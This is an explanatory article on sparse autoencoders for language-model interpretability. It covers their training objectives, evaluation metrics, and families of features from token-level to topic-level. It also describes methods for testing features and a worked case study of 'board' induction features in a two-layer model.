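# Context features in language models: what sparse autoencoders find, from local syntax to topic

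## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a context feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction and its own activation for each piece of text, which is zero most of the time. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, by reading the passages where it is active. Some features depend only on the current word, while context features depend on the surrounding text, for example on whether the word is inside a question or in an article about pets.

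*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to sparse coding, which vision researchers used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. By mid-2024, researchers had also applied them to commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained them on OpenAI's GPT-4.

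### What a language model passes from layer to layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector, which in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers. At the start this vector depends only on the token itself and, in some models, on its position. Every layer then adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

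$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has added its output.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

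### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Such a model is hard to interpret by examining its neurons (the individual units of an MLP) and attention heads one by one, because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Attention heads also tend to combine unrelated functions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and found only 14 whose ten main features were all closely related. They also checked one head without using an SAE. It copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses, and removing it hurt predictions on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

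The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts matter at any one token, a model can represent each concept with its own direction despite slight overlaps. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model can predict the next token with certainty in A but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always splits its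 probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The neuron that responds to two contexts therefore gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. SAEs can be used without settling whether superposition occurs, because they assume only that activations are roughly sums of a few meaningful directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be the activation of a model at one token position, in the residual stream or at the output of some component. The SAE first computes the feature activations $f(x)$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

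$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first equation is the encoder. It determines which features are active and how strongly. The second is the decoder, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

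With so many directions available, endless combinations add up to the same $x$. Training has to favour combinations with few active features, and the original loss does so with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A count of active features would measure sparsity more directly, but it does not change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn) could not reduce it. With the L1 penalty alone, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues hold each direction to length one, and Templeton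 and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

### One token rebuilt from three features

Suppose a text contains the words "My dog has a sensitive stomach. Which brand should I buy?" and take the token "brand". The model in this invented example has a residual stream of only four numbers, and at "brand" they are

$$x = (5.7,\ 3.3,\ 2.3,\ 0.7).$$

The SAE has five features, one more than the stream has dimensions. Its encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction and, for the last two features, subtracts 1 from the result. The decoder bias is zero.

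| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "brand" | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 6 |
| Inside a question that begins with "Which" | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Text about pets | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| Text in French | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.3 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −3.3 | 0 |

The decoder adds six times the first direction, three times the second and twice the third, which gives $\hat{x} = (5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5)$. Every number in the reconstruction mixes all three features, so the topic can't be read from a single coordinate. Because of superposition, the French feature's direction overlaps with the others, and without the subtraction it would have had an activation of 0.7 on an English sentence.

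The squared error is $4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$ and the activations sum to 11. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the loss is $0.16 + 0.11 = 0.27$.

### From a penalty to a fixed number of features

The L1 penalty also makes activations smaller than their true values, an effect called shrinkage. The three active directions in the example are at right angles to each other, so the best value for each activation under the penalty is its true value minus $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the activations fall from 6, 3 and 2 to 5.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The token feature loses a twelfth of its strength and the topic feature loses a quarter. A feature that contributes only a little to each token always loses a larger share of its strength than one that contributes more, however many tokens it is active on.

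Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs at each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. This removes shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Switching to TopK cut the number of active features per token from about 150 to 50, with reconstructions at least as good.

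However, a fixed $k$ allows every token the same number of features. With $k = 2$, the SAE in the example would drop the topic feature at "brand", and the squared error would rise from 0.16 to 4.16. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number vary by token. Their SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. If $k = 2$ and "brand" is in a batch with one other token, whose activations are 7 and 1, the four largest values are 7, 6, 3 and 2, so "brand" keeps all three of its features and the other token keeps one.

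On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, had the fewest. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. Another common design, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

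### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the example, it is 3 for the one token shown. Kissane and colleagues report values between 3 and 21 for the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, and Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 for each of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

A dead feature is one that is never active on a large sample of text, often ten million tokens. Dead features can make a dictionary's nominal size overstate how many working features it has. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, respectively, so the largest had about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could be dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing the encoder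 as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining reconstruction error.

The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction. He and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2},$$

which is $1 - 0.16/49.16$, or 99.7%, in the example. Gao and colleagues instead compare the error with that of always predicting the average activation. This is a harder standard, since it gives an SAE no credit for reproducing the average, and figures from different papers are not always comparable.

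Loss recovered measures whether the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Write $\mathrm{CE}$ for the model's prediction loss in three conditions: untouched, with the reconstruction put in, and with the activation set to zero. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

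The dictionary of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss. A high score can overstate how good an SAE is, because setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins a model, and almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

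None of these measures shows that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, without explaining anything, by giving each activation its own feature. Determining whether a feature has a meaning, and what it is, requires separate tests of the text where it is active and of its effects.

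### Families of features and their names

When researchers read through the features of an SAE, the same few patterns of activation keep coming up.

| Family | When the feature is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token feature | On one token wherever it occurs | Every "P" at the start of a word |
| Token-in-context feature | On one token, only in a certain kind of text | "the" in mathematical prose |
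| Induction feature | On a token that came before a particular other token earlier in the text, which the feature then predicts | The second "black" after "blackboard", predicting "board" |
| Local context feature | For a short stretch with a clear end | From "Which" to the question mark |
| High-level context feature | Through most of a text with one subject, language or format | Text about pets |

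The last three names come from Kissane and colleagues, who do not regard their list as complete. They also call local context features "short-range" and high-level ones "long-range". Bricken and colleagues use only the term "context features", and their main examples, such as DNA sequences and text in base64 (a code that writes data as letters and digits), belong to the high-level family. They also found that a single-token feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several token-in-context features in a larger one, so the boundary between the first two families shifts with dictionary size.

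Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish high-level, or semantic, features from low-level, or syntactic, ones. They expect a feature for plant biology to stay active throughout a sentence that explains photosynthesis, and a feature for plural nouns to be active on "plants" but not on the neighbouring words. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, call features slow or fast depending on how long they stay active, and treat the distinction as a continuous scale.

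These vocabularies only partly overlap. "Syntactic" and "fast" both cover token features, but it is not clear whether either term covers a feature that stays active for a ten-word question. "Slow" features also need not be "semantic", since a feature for text in capital letters can stay active for a page without indicating the subject. A feature for the name of a disease is semantic but may be active on only a single token.

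### One token position at a time

The single $x$ in the equations above is the activation at one position. A standard SAE has no access to the earlier tokens or their activations. Training usually discards token order too. He and colleagues, for example, shuffle their activations because those from the same document are too similar. BatchTopK does not give the SAE access to context either, although the tokens in a batch share a budget of active features. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that using a standard SAE amounts to assuming that the features of different tokens are statistically independent.

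An SAE reads the vector at one token position at a time, so any context a feature reflects must already be in that vector, and only attention can bring it there from other tokens. Before the first attention layer, the vector for "brand" is the same in a text about dogs as in a text about cars, apart from any information about position. An SAE trained at that point could not have a pet feature that is active on "brand" only in the dog text. In later layers, attention heads can have carried information forward from earlier tokens such as "dog" and "Which". Kissane and colleagues used attribution to confirm that their pet and question features draw mainly on such tokens.

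Finding few topic features in a dictionary is weaker evidence about the model, which may still keep track of the topic. Bhalla and colleagues argue that standard SAEs are biased towards shallow, token-level patterns even where the model represents more. This is plausible because an SAE can activate only a few features on each token. Representing a topic that runs through 500 tokens takes up one of those features on all 500, and the training loss doesn't take into account that the topic is the same each time.

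## How a feature is tested and sorted into a family

Training an SAE produces unlabeled feature directions. To learn what a feature represents, researchers read text where it is active, guess a rule for when it activates, and test the guess on more text and on the model's predictions. They use the same evidence to sort the feature into a family. Kissane and colleagues took much of this procedure from Bricken and colleagues and added ways to trace a feature back to attention heads and earlier tokens.

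### Reading examples on a dashboard

A dashboard is a page of evidence about one feature. The attention study's version shows the 20 passages where the feature is most active, a random sample of passages where it is less active, the heads and earlier tokens that contribute most, and the next tokens that the feature makes more likely.

Passages that activate a feature weakly matter because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. One of them, blinded, rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

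Kissane and colleagues had two raters, both authors, examine 30 randomly chosen live features from each SAE. The raters applied fairly strict criteria, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top passages and in the weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, the share they judged interpretable ranged from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4.

These percentages are rough because each layer has only 30 features, and most of the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The interval runs from 41% to 77% for layer 8, where 18 features passed, and from 61% to 92% for layer 10, where 24 passed, so the study does not establish that the two layers differ. The average over all 12 layers, 80%, is much more precise, to within about four points either way, because it draws on 360 features. The intervals account only for chance in which features were sampled, not for mistakes by the raters. The raters inspected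 the features together, so there is no rate of agreement between independent judgments.

### Checking the guess with a proxy

A proxy is a simple rule that marks the tokens where a feature should be active. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues scored each piece of text $s$ by $\log\big(P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})/P(s)\big)$, which is positive when the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the full dataset. For the question feature, Kissane and colleagues marked the ten tokens after each "Which", stopping early at punctuation. For the pet feature, they marked every token after a word from a handwritten list, such as "dog" or "canine".

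Comparing the marks with the feature's activations gives two measures:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{tokens both active and marked}}{\text{active tokens}}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{tokens both active and marked}}{\text{marked tokens}}.$$

If a feature is active on 80 tokens and the proxy marks 100, with 60 in common, its specificity (which statisticians would call precision) is 75% and its sensitivity is 60%. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity, since a feature that is active only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. Low sensitivity can have a harmless cause. For example, their Arabic feature missed the prefix "al-" in several places, and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

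Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the dataset but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Kissane and colleagues found that the question feature and an induction feature that predicts "board" are also less specific at low activations. They suggest that the proxies miss some valid cases, that a dictionary of 16,000 features is too small and has to combine existing features to represent missing ones, and that superposition makes directions interfere. Both teams argue that strong activations matter more because they change the model's predictions more. That is reasonable for judging what a feature mostly does, but it leaves many weak activations unexplained.

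Crude proxies cause some of the apparent errors. The pet rule keeps marking tokens after a text has moved on from dogs. An earlier post by the same team, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), reports that every false positive of the "Which" feature at medium activations was a question with a lowercase "which", a case the rule had left out. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between their base64 feature and its proxy, and they mostly blame the proxy, which also marks hexadecimal numbers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the mismatches, so a revised rule needs to be tested on a fresh sample. Many features are never tested against a proxy at all. Bricken and colleagues chose theirs partly because the contexts were easy to define, and note that a proxy for text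 about fantasy games would be hard to write.

### Measuring the effect on the next token

SAE training uses the model's activations and ignores its predictions, so a feature's effect on those predictions is separate evidence about its meaning. The quickest check is the direct logit effect. For an SAE trained on attention outputs it is

$$W_U W_O\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the heads' outputs into the residual stream, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary. For the question feature, question marks are near the top of the list.

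Bricken and colleagues point out three ways such a list can overstate a feature's role. The effect may be tiny once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature may be active only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely. And the calculation simplifies the model's rescaling step. In a model with many layers, it also leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature.

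Ablation avoids most of these problems. The researcher sets the feature's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model, and records how the loss changes at each token. If removing the feature lowers the probability of a correct "?" from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss there rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Ablating the Arabic feature made predictions of Arabic characters worse and slightly improved the prediction of a full stop, which other scripts also use. Kissane and colleagues also add up the loss increases over millions of tokens and calculate what share occurs at the token the feature should predict, as they did for the "board" feature.

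### Tracing a feature to heads and earlier tokens

At each position, head $j$ of an attention layer produces a vector $z_j$. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on these vectors joined end to end, before $W_O$ mixes them. Each feature's direction therefore has one slice per head, $d_i = (d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots)$, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. Weight-based head attribution is the share of head $k$ in the total length:

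$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}.$$

This needs no text, so a researcher can compute it for a whole dictionary at once. Direct feature attribution (DFA) instead explains the activation on a particular token. The encoder's weights for the feature, $w_i$, also have one slice per head, and the value before the ReLU is a sum over heads plus the encoder bias $b_i$:

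$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = b_i + \sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j.$$

Each head's output is in turn a weighted sum over source tokens, $z_j = \sum_s A_{j,s}\, v_{j,s}$. Here $A_{j,s}$ is the attention weight that head $j$ gives to token $s$, and the value vector $v_{j,s}$ is the information it takes from there. Substituting gives DFA by source token:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = b_i + \sum_j \sum_s A_{j,s}\,\big(w_{i,j} \cdot v_{j,s}\big).$$

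The attention weights depend on the text and sum to one, so replacing "Which" with another word would also change the weight on every other token, and the effects of separate tokens could not simply be added together. Freezing the attention pattern means treating the weights from the actual text as constants. Only multiplication and addition remain, so the contributions sum exactly to $f_i^{\text{pre}} - b_i$. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the split also holds for the activation wherever the feature is active.

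Take the token "brand" from the earlier pet example, and suppose that an SAE on a layer with four heads has a question feature with these invented values:

| Head | Length of decoder slice | Head attribution | From "Which" | From "brand" | From other tokens | DFA by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 39% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 28% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 28% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
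| 4 | 0.1 | 6% | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 100% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Head 1 gives "Which" an attention weight of 0.6, and the product $w_{i,1} \cdot v_{1,s}$ for that token is 3, so the contribution is 1.8. The contributions from all heads add up to 4.0, and the encoder bias of −1 brings the activation to 3. Across all heads, "Which" supplies 3.6 of the 4.0, so the feature depends mainly on the word that opened the question.

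Kissane and colleagues summarize a head's contributions over a whole dataset by squaring them, adding them up and dividing by the same total for all heads. They call this the fraction of variance explained. At the token above, head 1 would get $4.00/6.64$, or 60%, although it supplies half of the unsquared sum. Squaring gives more weight to larger contributions and hides whether a contribution was positive or negative.

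The two attribution methods can disagree. For the real "Which" feature, DFA identified one head as important that head attribution did not, an anomaly the researchers say they don't fully understand. Some disagreement is expected because head attribution uses only the decoder weights, while DFA uses the encoder and the heads' actual outputs. Neither method explains why a head attended to "Which".

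### Scoring descriptions automatically

Dictionaries with millions of features are far too large to read by hand. In autointerpretation, one language model writes a short description of a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring the predictions:

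- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides whether each passage as a whole activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place.

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

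A feature's family affects its scores. A description that names the right token but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. An example is "the word 'the'" for a feature that is active on "the" only in mathematics. A gap between the two scores therefore suggests a token-in-context feature. High-level context features are at a disadvantage because the describing model sees windows of only 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to capture features with longer contexts poorly.

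Scores for single features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different text collections, random draws of examples, describing models and wordings. It measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means perfect consistency. When only the random draw changed, this share was about zero for simulation, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models tested. Detection was the steadiest score overall, reaching 0.75 and 0.85 when only the describing model changed. Averages over many features varied much less, so a dictionary's average score is more trustworthy than the rank of one feature in it.

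The number of marked tokens in a test item can also reveal whether the item is correct. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Wrong examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and correct ones 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, with the number in wrong examples known in advance, reached 96.9% balanced accuracy, while language models given the descriptions reached 83.8%. Removing the cue left the scores of the one model retested about the same, so Chen did not find that the models exploited it. On text without such cues, another scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right description and 0.01 when it was given a shuffled one. The descriptions therefore do carry information, but a high fuzzing score from these items is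 weak evidence of it.

*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgments 97.3% of the time, but even a judge that agrees with people on every item can give a misleading score if the items are badly chosen.

A feature with a good description can still have poor sensitivity, meaning that it fails to activate on many texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write ten new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, without using its description, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with autointerpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts. Human raters found 79% of the texts that didn't activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples.

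The study had to leave out features that were too rare or that stopped firing when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionary. Features that depend on distant words are especially likely to fail the second filter, so the results provide little evidence about topic features.

### Probing with short controlled contexts

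Examples from a text collection show only the contexts the collection contains. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that can also construct new contexts. The agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own tests. It places each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary into a short template, such as a text-start marker followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature.

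One feature of Gemma 2 2B did not activate on any token in that template. When the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, most strongly "soundness" and "flawless". Only the added word changed, so the experiment directly shows that the feature depends on context. Another feature's corpus examples were mostly the word "the", but probing found Italian forms such as "nella" and related words in several other languages.

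The agent writes separate descriptions of what activates the feature and what the feature makes the model predict, then a third that connects them. To test the first, a language model writes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate the feature and a set $B$ of similar prompts that should not. With a threshold $\tau$, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)>\tau], \qquad \mathrm{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)\le\tau].$$

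The first score measures sensitivity, and the second measures whether the feature stays inactive on near misses, which is a harder test than random text. Both scores must reach 0.8, and the agent can revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds. The share of 250 features that passed all tests rose from 8% to 80%, though some of that gain may come from keeping the best of several attempts.

On 100 features, the harmonic mean of the two scores averaged 88.5% when the agent started from short contexts and 91.4% when it started from corpus examples. Probing a single feature takes less computation than scanning the corpus, but probing all 100 took more than one scan. Probing is better at finding what activates a feature than at measuring how long the feature stays active, which requires longer text.

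### Telling the families apart

Features are sorted into families by how long they stay active, which earlier tokens contribute to their activation, and which next tokens they make more likely. The table adds the last two kinds of evidence to the activation patterns given earlier. Kissane and colleagues checked each of the last three rows on one feature, while the first two rows are expectations based on the definitions.

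| Family | Main source tokens | Next tokens it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Token feature | The current token | Common continuations of that token |
| Token-in-context feature | The current token and words that mark the context | Continuations that fit the context |
| Induction feature | An earlier copy of the token it predicts | That token |
| Local context feature | The word that opened the stretch, such as "Which" | The mark that closes it, such as "?" |
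| High-level context feature | Words on the subject throughout the text | More words on the subject |

Sorting a feature into a family takes more than one measure. A token feature and an induction feature can both be active on one token at a time, but only the induction feature depends on an earlier occurrence of the token it predicts. An induction feature for "dog" and a topic feature for pets both make "dog" more likely as the next token, but the topic feature stays active longer.

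The tokens a feature makes more likely to come next can also express a different concept from the text that activates it. Liu and colleagues judged this to be true of 70.7% of the 215 features they examined, all of which had well-supported descriptions. One feature was active on "tourism" and made "Malibu" and "Kauai" more likely. The exact percentage is uncertain, because two researchers who classified 40 features independently agreed on only 70% of them. Since the families are defined mainly by when a feature is active, its effect on predictions works better as a check than as the basis for sorting.

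The line between local and high-level context features is the least exact. Kissane and colleagues look for a clear ending, such as a question mark or a closing bracket, and set no minimum length. They trained their SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so a feature that stays active for a whole sequence may reflect a paragraph rather than a whole document. The measured duration also depends on whether weak activations count, which researchers understand least. Luo and colleagues replace the judgment with a learned number for each feature's persistence.

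Other recent work uses a language model to sort features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o name the dominant type of trigger for each feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies explicit cut-offs to ten strong activations of a feature. The feature is a surface feature if one rule about wording or form explains at least eight of them, and a semantic one if a single concept is the best explanation for at least six. The cut-offs make the decision easier to repeat, but they do not measure how long a feature stays active. A feature active only on words for pain, such as "ache" and "sore", and one active through a whole medical article could both count as semantic.

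## Induction features and other features that recall earlier tokens

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction feature predicts B when A appears again. Researchers knew how language models make such predictions before they began training SAEs on attention layers, so they could compare these features with that mechanism.

### How a model predicts "board" after "black"

Suppose a text reads "The black board faces the black". The words "black board" have occurred once, so "board" is a good guess for the next token. The standard mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers:

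1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "board" now contains the information that the previous token was "black".
2. In the later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the second "black", with the previous-token information at every position. Only "board" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "board" and copies its identity to the second "black", which raises the logit of "board".

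For the comparison in step 2, the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can attend to. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With an invented score of 5 for a match and 0 for anything else, the result is:

| Token | Previous token | Score | Attention weight |
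|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| black | The | 0 | 0.7% |
| board | black | 5 | 96.7% |
| faces | board | 0 | 0.7% |
| the | faces | 0 | 0.7% |
| black | the | 0 | 0.7% |

Without the previous-token head, nothing in the vector at "board" would connect it with "black". A model with a single attention layer therefore can't predict repeats this way.

Barez and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour when the same token occurs at positions $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$. The head gives a high attention weight from position $j$ to position $i+1$, and its output raises the logit of the token at $i+1$. In the example, $i$ is 2 and $j$ is 6.

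An induction head works for any repeated pair of tokens. If "black bird" appeared earlier in the text, the head would copy "bird" when "black" appeared again. An induction feature is narrower because it covers only one predicted token. A "board" feature is active on the second "black" if "board" followed the first "black", and on the second "chalk" if "board" followed the first "chalk". It is not active on the second "black" if "bird" followed the first.

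### The "board" feature in a two-layer model

Kissane and colleagues studied such a feature in GELU-2L, a small research model with two layers. Their SAE decomposed the second layer's attention output into 16,384 features. They number layers and heads from zero, so "head 1.6" is the seventh head in the second layer.

They first traced the feature backwards. According to DFA, head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variance over ten million tokens. It behaves as an induction head on sequences of repeated random tokens, and most of its contribution to the feature comes from earlier "board" tokens. These tokens account for more than 99.9% of the variance where the feature's activation is above 5.

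*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* looked for the first half of the mechanism by altering a text so that the feature was no longer active, then swapping activations between the original and altered runs. The experiment showed that the feature needs the output of head 0.2, a previous-token head in the first layer. The evidence for this step is weaker than for head 1.6, because the experiment used a single example and the paper does not explain the rest of the first layer's role.

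The feature's effects also fit the hypothesis. It raises the likelihood of "board" more than that of any other token. When the researchers ablated the feature, 82% of the increase in loss fell on positions where "board" was the correct next token. They also separated the feature's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the MLP that follows. Removing the direct effect increased loss more, and 84% of that increase was on correct "board" predictions. The share was only 55% for the effect through the MLP, so the feature may have a further role there that the team did not study.

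Kissane and colleagues tested the feature on a random sequence of tokens that repeats, and it was active only where "board" was due. This result counts against two other hypotheses that could explain much of the earlier evidence. A feature that responded to any repeated token, whatever came after it, would have been active throughout the repeat, and one that merely registered that "board" had occurred would have stayed active on later tokens.

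The other possibility was a general feature for "the next token is 'board'". The researchers wrote a sentence about a student in a classroom who runs her fingernails down a chalk-, where the model confidently predicts "board" without any repetition. The feature was inactive, but it became active when they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. This test separates induction from ordinary prediction better than the others, because the model predicts the same token in both versions.

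In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the text met their rule for "board" induction but the feature was inactive. They read all of them and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another token was a better one. In one piece of code, for instance, an opening quotation mark comes before "board" once and before "on" in most of the lines that follow. The explanation is convincing for such cases, although the researchers were judging their own hypothesis. Calculating the feature's sensitivity would also require the number of tokens the rule marked.

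### Finding the rest of the family automatically

If there is a feature for "board", there should be others for other tokens. The team searched for them in two steps. They first selected every feature for which head 1.6 had at least 60% of the head attribution, which gave 586 candidates. They then tested how each candidate behaved:

- Find the token B whose logit the feature raises most.
- Take 200 random passages that contain B.
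- Check that the feature is inactive on A the first time a pair "A B" occurs, and active on A when the pair occurs again.

A feature passed if it behaved this way more than 60% of the time. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features that got less than 10% of their attribution from head 1.6. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, 443 of the 450 features switched off, which confirms that those features depend on the head.

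The behavioural test was necessary because head 1.6 also has other functions. One feature that the team attributed to it predicts variable names in code and never passed the test. On tokens where that feature is active, the model's average loss rose from 0.26 to 0.77 without head 1.6 but hardly changed without another head from the same layer.

Kissane and colleagues estimate that the family makes up about 5% of the SAE's live features, which fits the 586 candidates. About 24% of the dictionary was dead, leaving some 12,450 live features, and the 450 that passed are 3.6% of those. Neither number is exact. The search missed any induction feature that relies mainly on other heads, such as head 1.4, which also shows some induction behaviour. The researchers also did not use DFA to check that the information came from the earlier B. They call the method a crude proof of concept and expect many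 false positives and false negatives.

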